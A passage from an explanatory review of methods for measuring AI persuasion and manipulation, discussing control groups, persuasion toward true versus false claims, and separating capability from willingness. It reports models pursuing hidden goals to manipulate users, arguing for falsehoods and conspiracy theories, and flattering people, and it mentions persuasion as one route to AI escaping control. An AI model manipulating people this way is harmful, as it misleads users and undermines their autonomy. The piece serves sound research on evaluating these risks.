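In health, by contrast, the AI strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did when it had a goal but no instructions to manipulate (odds ratio 0.73, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). People also rated it less knowledgeable in health, at 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics kept it close to the information in its instructions.

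The cards probably also contributed to the finding that the AI was least effective in health. The health cards were reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. The manipulative AI strengthened beliefs in 59 per cent of eligible participants in health and 49 per cent in finance, but its odds ratio relative to the cards was only 1.04 in health, compared with 4.76 in finance, because the health cards strengthened beliefs much more often than the finance cards did.

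Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These tests pooled all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so they show that participants in India changed their views or made commitments at different rates, but not that the AI's effect was different there.

### More tactics without more effect

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish efficacy from propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative tactics under stated conditions, whether or not they work. They measured propensity in the policy conversations by having a language model check every reply for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" (casting some group as bad or to blame). Cues appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the AI was instructed to manipulate and 8.8 per cent when it was not, but the two versions'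 effects did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Training these tactics out of a model might therefore leave its power over people's opinions almost unchanged.

However, the result does not show that the tactics are useless. The comparison of flipped beliefs had a little over 500 people in each group, and the 95 per cent interval for the true difference runs from about 3 percentage points fewer flips with the tactics to 10 points more. The groups also differed less in their exposure to the tactics than the shares of replies suggest. If cues appeared independently in each of five replies, about 84 per cent of the instructed conversations would contain at least one, but so would 37 per cent of the others. Even if seeing a cue raised a person's chance of flipping by 15 points, the groups would differ by only about 7 points, and a trial of this size would often fail to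 detect that difference.

The same arithmetic applies when comparing an old version of a system with a new one. With groups this large, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, say between 45 and 50 per cent, a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group.

Outside policy, the instructions to manipulate sometimes made a difference, raising the share of strengthened beliefs from 42 to 49 per cent in finance and from 50 to 59 per cent in health, and the share of flipped beliefs in health from 41 to 55 per cent. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated their automatic judge, so it isn't known whether the model used more of the tactics in these cases or changed in some other way. The AI given only a goal was also told not to deceive,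 so the instructions differed in more than one respect.

In an analysis of single cues, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while participants were more likely to change their beliefs where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and the influence could run in either direction. A model might appeal to guilt because a participant is resisting, in which case guilt would be associated with failure even if it helped a little.

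The cue counts are uncertain. The automatic judge was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples labelled by academic experts. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched ordinary people's labels only 57 per cent of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of these hard cases agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance (an alpha of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement), and agreed with ordinary people no more than chance. False flags distort the counts most when cues are rare. If the judge wrongly flagged 3 per cent of clean replies, about a third of the flags behind the 8.8 per cent figure would be false, compared with about 7 per cent of those behind the 30.3 per cent figure.

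### Whether a transcript can stand in for a trial

Trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators would like to estimate efficacy from transcripts alone. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. In their study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the group, the model had a harmful hidden aim, a benign one or none, and it was given the person's profile in some groups. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how strongly they believed a related statement, such as that investing more is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. The researchers call their framework and data PUPPET.

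They then scored every conversation with prompts from published methods for detecting manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation (between −0.05 and 0.04) with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a 1-to-5 rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

This test is severe and not entirely fair to the detectors. Shen and colleagues used the size of each change regardless of direction, so a person who moved away from the AI's advice counted the same as one who moved towards it. Ratings on a 100-point slider also vary even when nothing has happened to change them. And as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, many of these detectors are only meant to recognise manipulative language, which can be present even when the manipulation fails.

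Four language models did better when asked to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the starting rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. But their typical error was 20 to 22 points, and people's actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so assuming the average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. Adding participants' personal details did not consistently help. At present, a transcript gives some idea of who moved, but researchers still need to ask people for their ratings.

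### What each control group isolates

A trial measures the difference between two groups, and what that difference means depends on the control group. In the invented trial below, 60 per cent of people choose a risky fund after talking to an AI with a hidden goal of promoting it.

| Control group | Choose risky fund | Difference | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 30% | 30 points | Everything about the encounter |
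| One-sided text | 40% | 20 points | Conversation, extra content and tactics |
| Neutral chat | 35% | 25 points | The goal and whatever the AI does to reach it |
| Human adviser with the same goal | 55% | 5 points | The advantage of this AI over this person |
| Same facts, no goal | 48% | 12 points | Framing, emphasis, pressure and false claims |

All five differences are correct, but they measure different things. Comparison with a no-contact group shows the system's full influence and accounts for people who would have changed their answer the second time anyway. Akbulut and colleagues had no such group. Their cards were themselves persuasive, so the trials measure how much the AI added to the effect of one-sided reading, but don't show how far the cards alone moved anyone.

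A human adviser is a useful control when deciding whether to replace a salesman with a chatbot, but this comparison isolates manipulation poorly because the salesman may also be manipulative. Even a contest between AI and expert human persuaders only ranks them by persuasiveness.

Using a neutral chat as the control removes the effect of simply talking to a machine. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this control in a trial with 233 people, who made either financial choices or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each scenario had one option the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful. The control AI tried to help, a second AI had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal plus a set of established psychological tactics.

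In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases with the helpful AI, 42.3 per cent with the AI that had a hidden goal, and 41.5 per cent with the AI that had both the goal and a list of tactics. The financial rates were 28.3, 61.4 and 59.6 per cent (the paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the first two). Here too, most of the effect came with the goal, and adding the tactics made little difference. However, the groups were small, and the AI with only a goal could still use tactics of its own.

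The "neutral" AI was instructed to benefit the user, so it was not neutral either. In the financial scenarios, people who talked to it switched to the best option in 31.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for the two manipulative versions. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm the manipulative AI did with the good the "neutral" one did, and separating the two would require a group that had no contact with an AI.

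The control that comes closest to isolating manipulation gives people the same facts from an AI that isn't trying to persuade them. The evaluator could collect the true claims that the persuading AI made and give them to a second copy of the model, with instructions to present them, answer questions and favour neither side. Both groups then have a conversation of similar length with an equally fluent and knowledgeable system, and the difference between them is how the persuading AI delivered its case, including anything it made up.

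This control can't detect a system that misleads people entirely by choosing which true facts to mention. If both groups hear the same lopsided selection, its effect cancels out. Comparing the system with neutral chat keeps that effect, provided the neutral AI can draw on all the facts, so it helps to run both controls. In the invented trial, the 25 points between neutral chat and the hidden-goal AI divide into 13 for the selection of facts (from 35 to 48 per cent) and 12 for the delivery (from 48 to 60). Neither part is pure manipulation, since an honest advocate also picks her best points and puts them vividly. But the 12 points are much closer to it than the 30 measured against a no-contact group. Neither Akbulut and colleagues nor Sabour and colleagues included a group that received the same facts, so their results can't be divided in this way.

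### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

The definition of harm determines how much of this an evaluator needs to measure. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Process harm occurs whenever a system tries to bypass someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person.

Assessing process harm requires measuring propensity. This takes a list of forbidden tactics, conversations that resemble real use, and a judge who can recognise the tactics reliably. The measurement doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind, so a developer can do it before release. Judging is the hard part, as the disagreement among experts, ordinary people and the automatic judge shows.

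Measuring outcome harm requires a trial and also a standard for what is good for each participant. Suppose an AI moves an extra 15 people in 100 into a risky fund. If nine of them are about to retire and six are young savers who had been too cautious, it has hurt nine people and perhaps helped six, but its efficacy is 15 points whatever the mix. Akbulut and colleagues call their efficacy measure a proxy for outcome harm, but it is a loose one because it counts a move toward the steady fund the same as a move toward the risky one. Sabour and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by deciding in advance which option was best. Their results depend on that decision, which is easier to defend when the options are fictional products than when they are ways to handle a quarrel.

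The law can require evidence of outcomes. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. No ethical experiment can set out to cause significant harm, so evaluators have to extrapolate from small losses to large ones. The results of Akbulut and colleagues give little support to their hope that counting tactics could give early warning of harmful outcomes, so evaluators still have to measure both kinds of harm separately.

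### How far the laboratory resembles life

The participants in the Google DeepMind trials were paid volunteers from crowd-working platforms who knew they were in a study, so some may have guessed what the researchers wanted and responded accordingly. Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose health conditions made them vulnerable to distress. That was the right thing to do, but it excluded some of the people a manipulative system might affect most.

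Invented products create a different problem, because people have little prior opinion for the AI to overcome. Akbulut and colleagues also barred people in the policy trials from leaving the browser window, so that they could not look up the invented organisations. In ordinary life, checking a claim elsewhere is one of people's main defences. Using invented products and preventing outside checks could both exaggerate the AI's influence. The results were mixed, though, as the AI moved people more on invented funds than on real policies, but less on invented supplements.

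Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may give in more easily when only a dollar is at stake, or they may pay too little attention for any argument to affect them. The trials also measured beliefs straight after a single conversation, so they can't show whether a change lasts or whether influence builds up over months. Gausen's team has run a month-long trial of AI companionship for that reason.

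Simulated users are cheaper than real participants but introduce their own distortions. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing a member of the public, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5 per cent of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate and in 22.3 per cent when it was not, more than double the rates with real people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people converse. Simulations are still useful for comparing one instruction with another. In a third set of simulated conversations, where the tested model's only job was to help the user decide, cues appeared in 1.9 per cent of replies. This suggests that a hidden goal makes manipulative cues far more common even without instructions to manipulate.

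*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, is inconsistent about how far they generalise. It calls the method a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but then notes in brackets that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The second statement is better supported. King adds that the company is still working out how to ethically test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

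The gap between experiments and real life is widest for the most alarming claims. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that AI systems have the abilities they would need to escape their developers' control. Persuasion is one of the eight properties it covers. The review rates the evidence for persuasion "weakly plausible", meaning that it points toward the ability but has serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of how likely the danger is. It is based on only two studies: a randomised trial of debates and an experiment in which models tried to sabotage people's decisions. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so the rating does not take account of the Google DeepMind and PUPPET trials.

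Those newer trials would probably not have changed the rating much. They add many more participants and more realistic topics, but a volunteer choosing between two sleeping tablets is in a very different position from an engineer deciding whether to shut down a system. The engineer is trained to be suspicious, can ask colleagues, and has a lot to lose by being wrong.

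## Comparing persuasion toward true and false conclusions

A trial with a good control group shows how far a system moves people, but a system that explains well can move them as far as one that sways them regardless of the facts. To distinguish the two, an evaluator can use questions with known answers and have the system argue for the right answer in a random half of the conversations and for a wrong one in the rest. The evaluator then measures how far people moved toward the side they heard. Sound reasons are easier to find for right answers, so a system that has become better at giving them should become more persuasive mainly when it argues for those answers.

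Suppose an old model moves people 10 points toward true conclusions and 4 points toward false ones on a 100-point scale of belief. A new version that scores 16 and 4 has become more informative, because it gained persuasiveness only when the claim was true. A new version that scores 16 and 10 has gained six points in both directions, so it has become more persuasive whether or not the claim is true. An evaluator who only had the models argue for true claims would record the same rise from 10 to 16 in both cases.

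What this means for users depends on how often the system is right. Let T be the movement toward truths, F the movement toward falsehoods, and q the share of conversations in which the system argues for the truth. On average, people then move toward the truth by

$$qT - (1-q)F$$

points, which is positive only if q is greater than F/(T + F).

| Version | T | F | Net movement if right 90% of the time | Net movement if right half the time | Does net harm if right less than |
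|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 4 | 8.6 | 3 | 29% |
| More informative | 16 | 4 | 14.0 | 6 | 20% |
| More persuasive whatever the truth | 16 | 10 | 13.4 | 3 | 38% |

If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the two new versions look almost equally good in ordinary use. The difference starts to matter when the system's accuracy slips or somebody uses it to mislead. If it is right only half the time, the version that scores 16 and 10 helps its users no more than the old model did.

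The test needs many people because it compares two noisy changes. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, the test needs about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting growth in the gap between T and F from 6 points to 12. Detecting the six-point rise in T alone would take about 350 people in total.

### How the scale can change the answer

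*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasion toward right and wrong answers. Participants earned money for right answers in a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two options per question. One group of 180 worked alone. Two groups of 354 chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another participant, earning a bonus for winning people over, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A random draw decided for each question whether the persuader had to argue for the right or wrong answer.

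| Share of answers correct | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when misleading them and raised it by 12.2 when informing them, so on this scale it was slightly better at misleading. But people working alone already got 70 per cent right, so there were far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. In net terms, Claude removed about 41 per cent of the errors when informing and spoiled about 22 per cent of the right answers when misleading, which makes it look nearly twice as good at informing. The two effects are almost equal when measured in odds, because informing roughly doubled the odds of a right answer and misleading roughly halved them. An evaluator therefore has to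 choose the scale before seeing the results, or pick questions that people working alone get right about half the time, where all three scales agree.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders is easier to interpret. In odds, it was about 1.3 to 1 for both true and false answers. (A separate measure, how often people complied with the persuader, gives about 1.4 for truths and 1.5 for falsehoods.) Compared with a paid human, Claude therefore resembles the invented model that scores 16 and 10. In a follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, accuracy rose 8.3 points when the model argued for right answers and fell 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones. The effect was larger for wrong answers even when measured in odds.

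Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question in the quiz, while its success at arguing for right ones did not fall significantly. The human persuaders' success held steady for both right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues think participants learned to discount the AI's arguments after catching it arguing for something they knew to be wrong. If so, a truth advantage can grow with experience, and a one-question test can't detect that growth.

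### One adviser or two

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave some reason to hope that persuasion would favour the truth by itself. Judges chose between two answers to reading questions from QuALITY, the collection Wen and colleagues also used, without having read the story. In a debate, two models that had the story argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was right half the time, and the judge could question the model. In both formats, the models could quote the story, and software marked quotations as verified if they matched the text.

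To make a model more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of each argument and used another model, which could not see the story, to pick the most convincing. They then gave each debater two ratings like those of chess players, one for arguing the right answer (E_C) and one for arguing the wrong answer (E_I). When a debater meets a copy of itself, the chance that the judge picks the right answer is

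$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_C - E_I)/400}}.$$

If the true and false sides have equal ratings, the judge is expected to pick the true side 50 per cent of the time. A 200-point lead for the true side raises this to 76 per cent, about the accuracy a language-model judge achieved with the most persuasive debaters.

In debates, the side arguing for the right answer gained a larger lead as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness helped models on the wrong side more than models on the right side, and the judge's accuracy fell. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debates, 78 per cent with consultants and 60 per cent with neither.

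Whether persuasion favours the truth depends on the arrangement as well as the model. A debater who misrepresents the story faces an opponent who has also read it. A consultant has no opponent, and the judge hasn't read the story. An ordinary assistant is much closer to a consultant. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, so selecting for persuasiveness had more room to improve their defence of wrong ones. The debate result also depended partly on the verified quotations. Without them, the judge's accuracy fell because a model defending a wrong answer could more easily make things up.

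### Into and out of conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) largely avoided the problem of scale by testing beliefs that started near the midpoint. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. The average rating in the first experiment was 55 out of 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

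| Model | Shift toward the theory when promoting it | Shift away when debunking it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

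The first two experiments found no significant difference between promoting and debunking. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are compatible with a truth advantage of at most about one point in the first and 3.6 points in the second. Despite the similar averages, debunking produced more large changes in the first experiment, moving 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent for promotion. The model led a few people to abandon a theory almost entirely, while moving many others part of the way towards believing one.

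An evaluator who relied on participants' ratings would have preferred the more harmful version. People in the first experiment rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and felt it gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting AI seemed less adversarial because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, which the debunking AI had to challenge.

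Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its success at promoting theories by about 60 per cent and had no clear effect on its debunking. Part of this drop came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and in which belief fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. GPT-5.2, also in the fourth experiment, followed the instruction to promote theories in only 21 per cent of conversations and usually argued the other side, so belief fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2 would show a very large truth advantage in a test comparing true and false conclusions, but this would be because it rarely argued for the false ones, not because its listeners recognised falsehood.

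The gap between debunking and promotion was much larger for what people would share than for what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking lowered the proportion who would publicly support the theory by 24 percentage points, while the most successful promoter raised it by about 9. An evaluator who measured sharing instead of belief would conclude that the same conversations strongly favoured the truth.

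### Who can resist a falsehood

Starting with uncertain people makes it easy to compare persuasion toward true and false conclusions, but it also selects people with little reason to resist. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show how much this selection matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, said how confident they were, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who had to defend an assigned answer.

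In the latest of the four experiments, the advisers were either other participants or GPT-5. On the final question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Human advisers persuaded people 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded them 78 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 63 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. Replacing the human with GPT-5 therefore raised the persuasion rate by 13 percentage points for truths and 30 for falsehoods, but with only 263 conversations on the final question, the difference between these two increases was not statistically significant.

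Pooling 677 conversations with AI advisers from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the truth advantage depended on how confident people were beforehand. Among people who were 50 per cent confident, their model predicts that the AI would convert 83 per cent of those who were wrong and 82 per cent of those who were right. At 90 per cent confidence, the figures are 77 and 60. The advantage comes almost entirely from confident people who are right, because they are harder to mislead. This fits the nearly even results of the first two conspiracy experiments. Evaluators can therefore produce a large truth advantage or none by choosing different questions. To compare an old model with a new one, they have to use the same questions and people with similar confidence.

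The conversation itself seems to help people notice errors. In an exploratory comparison among people who never learned the right answers, the AI persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when it argued for true answers and 48 per cent when it argued for false ones. When a single line stated which answer was correct, without any argument, the figures were 25 per cent for true answers and 32 per cent for false ones. But these people did not learn to distrust the AI. After it had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, it still talked 48 per cent of them out of a correct answer they had been confident about. Among people who had seen the right answer after each conversation, the figure was 21 per cent.

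Some of the measured advantage again came from the AI conceding. The models conceded in 8 per cent of conversations where their assigned position was false, and in one of 1,467 where it was true. Nearly half of these concessions came from one puzzle, in which the model had to maintain that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half of its day-10 size on day 5 (the correct answer is day 9). The model conceded in 54 per cent of attempts at this puzzle. Excluding every conversation with a concession left the pooled truth advantage just short of statistical significance.

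### Persuasion by volume of information

Hackenburg and colleagues studied political opinions and donations, which have no right answer, so they could not label one side true and the other false. They instead checked the factual claims made in the conversations. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again, while a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by supplying information, the approach that a 2025 study of model size and persuasion training had found most effective.

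The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

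Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. A tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds (0.0 points, 95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6).

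The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims by about two-thirds. It also lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well they felt understood by only 7. After adjustment for the number of claims, the AI and the human persuaders did not differ significantly. The number of claims also explained the results better than the confident wording that Liu and colleagues had linked to Claude's success. In the policy conversations, the AI used fewer words like "completely" and "totally" than the humans did.

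All this looks like competence, and listeners may end up better informed if the facts are right. But inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and just as strongly with people feeling they had learned a lot. People's sense of being lied to was barely related to how inaccurate the claims were.

Both readings can be correct. If they are, a system that makes more claims would become more persuasive toward false conclusions as well as true ones, like the invented model that scores 16 and 10. However, nobody randomly assigned the accuracy of the claims in the policy conversations, so these associations can't prove that true and false claims have the same effect.

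The conspiracy experiments are a more direct test because the researchers did change the accuracy. GPT-4o made about a dozen relevant checkable claims per conversation with or without the instruction to be accurate, yet the instruction greatly weakened its case for the theories, even when it agreed to argue for them. This suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Someone defending a false conclusion with only true statements has less good material to use. Honesty can therefore give the truth an advantage even with listeners who can't detect lies, but only if the developer makes the system keep to the facts.

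In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI's advantage in changing opinions extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Claude was instructed to describe concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The sums are small, but they show that the effect was not limited to questionnaire answers.

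Most of the effect on opinions did not last. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation study received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The remaining 1.9 points could still matter if people have such conversations every week, but the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Finding out whether true beliefs outlast false ones would require an experiment that compares persuasion toward each and follows up with participants later.

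### Value questions and selected truths

Whether Britain should admit more immigrants depends partly on what people value, so an evaluator can't label one answer true. The evaluator can test related factual questions, such as what immigration has done to wages in a particular industry. But a system may inform people about wages and still push them toward one side of the wider question, and a score based on the factual questions would not measure that push.

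Even on factual questions, a system that gets better at persuading people only of true conclusions may still be using unfair means. Jones and colleagues found that when the AI's first message contained flattery, the odds of winning the person over were about 2.5 times as high. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. If it did, a model that flattered people only when it was right would score well on this test while still manipulating them.

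Models can also mislead with true statements. In each of the first three experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief in the theories rose even in the quarter of conversations where the model promoted them with the most accurate claims. The increases were 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. The true-against-false test can detect this because the evaluator labels the conclusion as true or false, rather than the individual statements, and nearly all of these conclusions were false.

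The test fails when a true conclusion leads people to a false one that the evaluator didn't ask about. For example, an assistant might persuade people of the true claim that a fund beat inflation in eight of the past ten years, and many of them might wrongly infer that their savings are safe in it. If the evaluator asks only about inflation, the assistant gets full credit for informing people. To detect the problem, the evaluator has to ask people, before and after the conversation, about the conclusions they are likely to draw as well as the ones the assistant argues for.

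## Taking general capability and willingness out of the score

A persuasion score can rise because a model has become more capable in general, or fall because the model won't do the task, as when GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote. To find out how well such a model could persuade people if it tried, an evaluator has to separate the model's skill from its refusals. The evaluator still has to work out how much of that skill is general competence.

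### Checking a test against capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed checking any test meant to measure a safety property by running it on many models and seeing whether it ranks them differently from a measure of general capability. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation across the tests, and its value for each model served as that model's capability score. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety test, which compares how the two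 rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81 with capability, so a better score on it mostly reflects a more capable model. The correlation was 0.89 for QuALITY, the source of the reading questions in the experiments by Wen and by Khan, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena votes. It was −0.67 for a test of sycophancy on which higher scores meant safer models, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

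A low correlation with general capability doesn't make a test good, since a test that ranked models at random would also have one. A test with a high correlation can still be useful, because the correlation is measured across different models, and two versions of the same model may behave differently. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model states and what turns out to be true. Across chat models it tracked accuracy with a correlation of 0.96, so ranking them by it reveals little beyond their accuracy. But if a developer adjusts only how one model expresses confidence, its accuracy barely changes, and the Brier score can then show whether its confidence has become more realistic. Similarly, a persuasion test may be a poor way to rank models from different companies and still be useful for comparing an old version of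 a model with a new one.

### Nine persuasion tests on fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues applied this check to persuasion. They measured capability by averaging each model's scores on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, a test of instruction-following. The table shows the eight of their nine persuasion tests that gave stable rankings. GPT-4.1 mini played the listener in tests that needed one, so the results may not carry over to people.

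| Test | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one debate argument over another | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret codeword without noticing | 0.58 |
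| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the listener of a false answer | −0.57 |

The nine tests ranked the models in different orders, which suggests that persuasiveness is not a single ability. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Random error doesn't account for the low correlation, because correcting for each test's unreliability raised the average only to 0.29.

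The little agreement there was came mostly from the weaker models, which nearly every test ranked near the bottom. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five frontier models. The choice of test could therefore determine which frontier model looks most persuasive to a developer or regulator.

### Removing capability from a correlation

Two tests may agree only because both track capability. A partial correlation estimates how well they would agree among models of equal capability. If A and B are the tests and C is the capability score, it is

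$$r_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}.$$

The product in the numerator is the correlation we would expect between A and B if capability were all they had in common. The denominator rescales what remains after subtracting that product.

Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate at 0.56, but this correlation essentially disappears after controlling for capability, so it is little evidence that both measure persuasiveness. They correlate with capability at 0.90 and 0.63, and the product of those two correlations is 0.567. The numerator of the partial correlation is therefore 0.56 − 0.567 = −0.007, and dividing by the denominator of about 0.34 gives −0.02. Dementaviciute and colleagues report −0.01, and rounding can account for the difference.

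Controlling for capability has the opposite effect on False Claim and Reduce Meat, raising their correlation. Before the adjustment it is −0.11, which suggests the tests are unrelated or slightly opposed. Their correlations with capability are −0.57 and 0.63, so capability alone would produce a correlation of −0.36 between them. The numerator is therefore −0.11 + 0.36 = 0.25, and dividing by 0.64 gives 0.39. Among equally capable models, those that do better on one test tend to do better on the other. This is weak evidence, because with fifteen models a correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is zero.

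The 0.39 also doesn't measure persuasive skill with only intelligence removed. More capable models tended to score lower on False Claim, largely because they more often declined to argue for the falsehood. Capability and the share of declined attempts correlated at 0.76, so removing capability from this test also removes much of the difference in willingness. Half the capability score comes from instruction-following, so the adjustment may also remove some of a model's general tendency to follow instructions.

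### Ability and willingness

It is better to measure willingness directly. If w is the share of attempts in which a model does what the test asks, s is its success rate in those attempts, and everything else counts as zero, then

$$\text{score} = w \times s.$$

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never openly refused the False Claim task, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did support the claim, it convinced the listener 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. If its corrections never convinced the listener of the falsehood, its score would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 0.33. A model that supported the claim 88 per cent of the time, as the most willing model in the study did, but had only the median success rate would score much higher, at 0.88 × 0.63, or 0.55, despite being much less persuasive.

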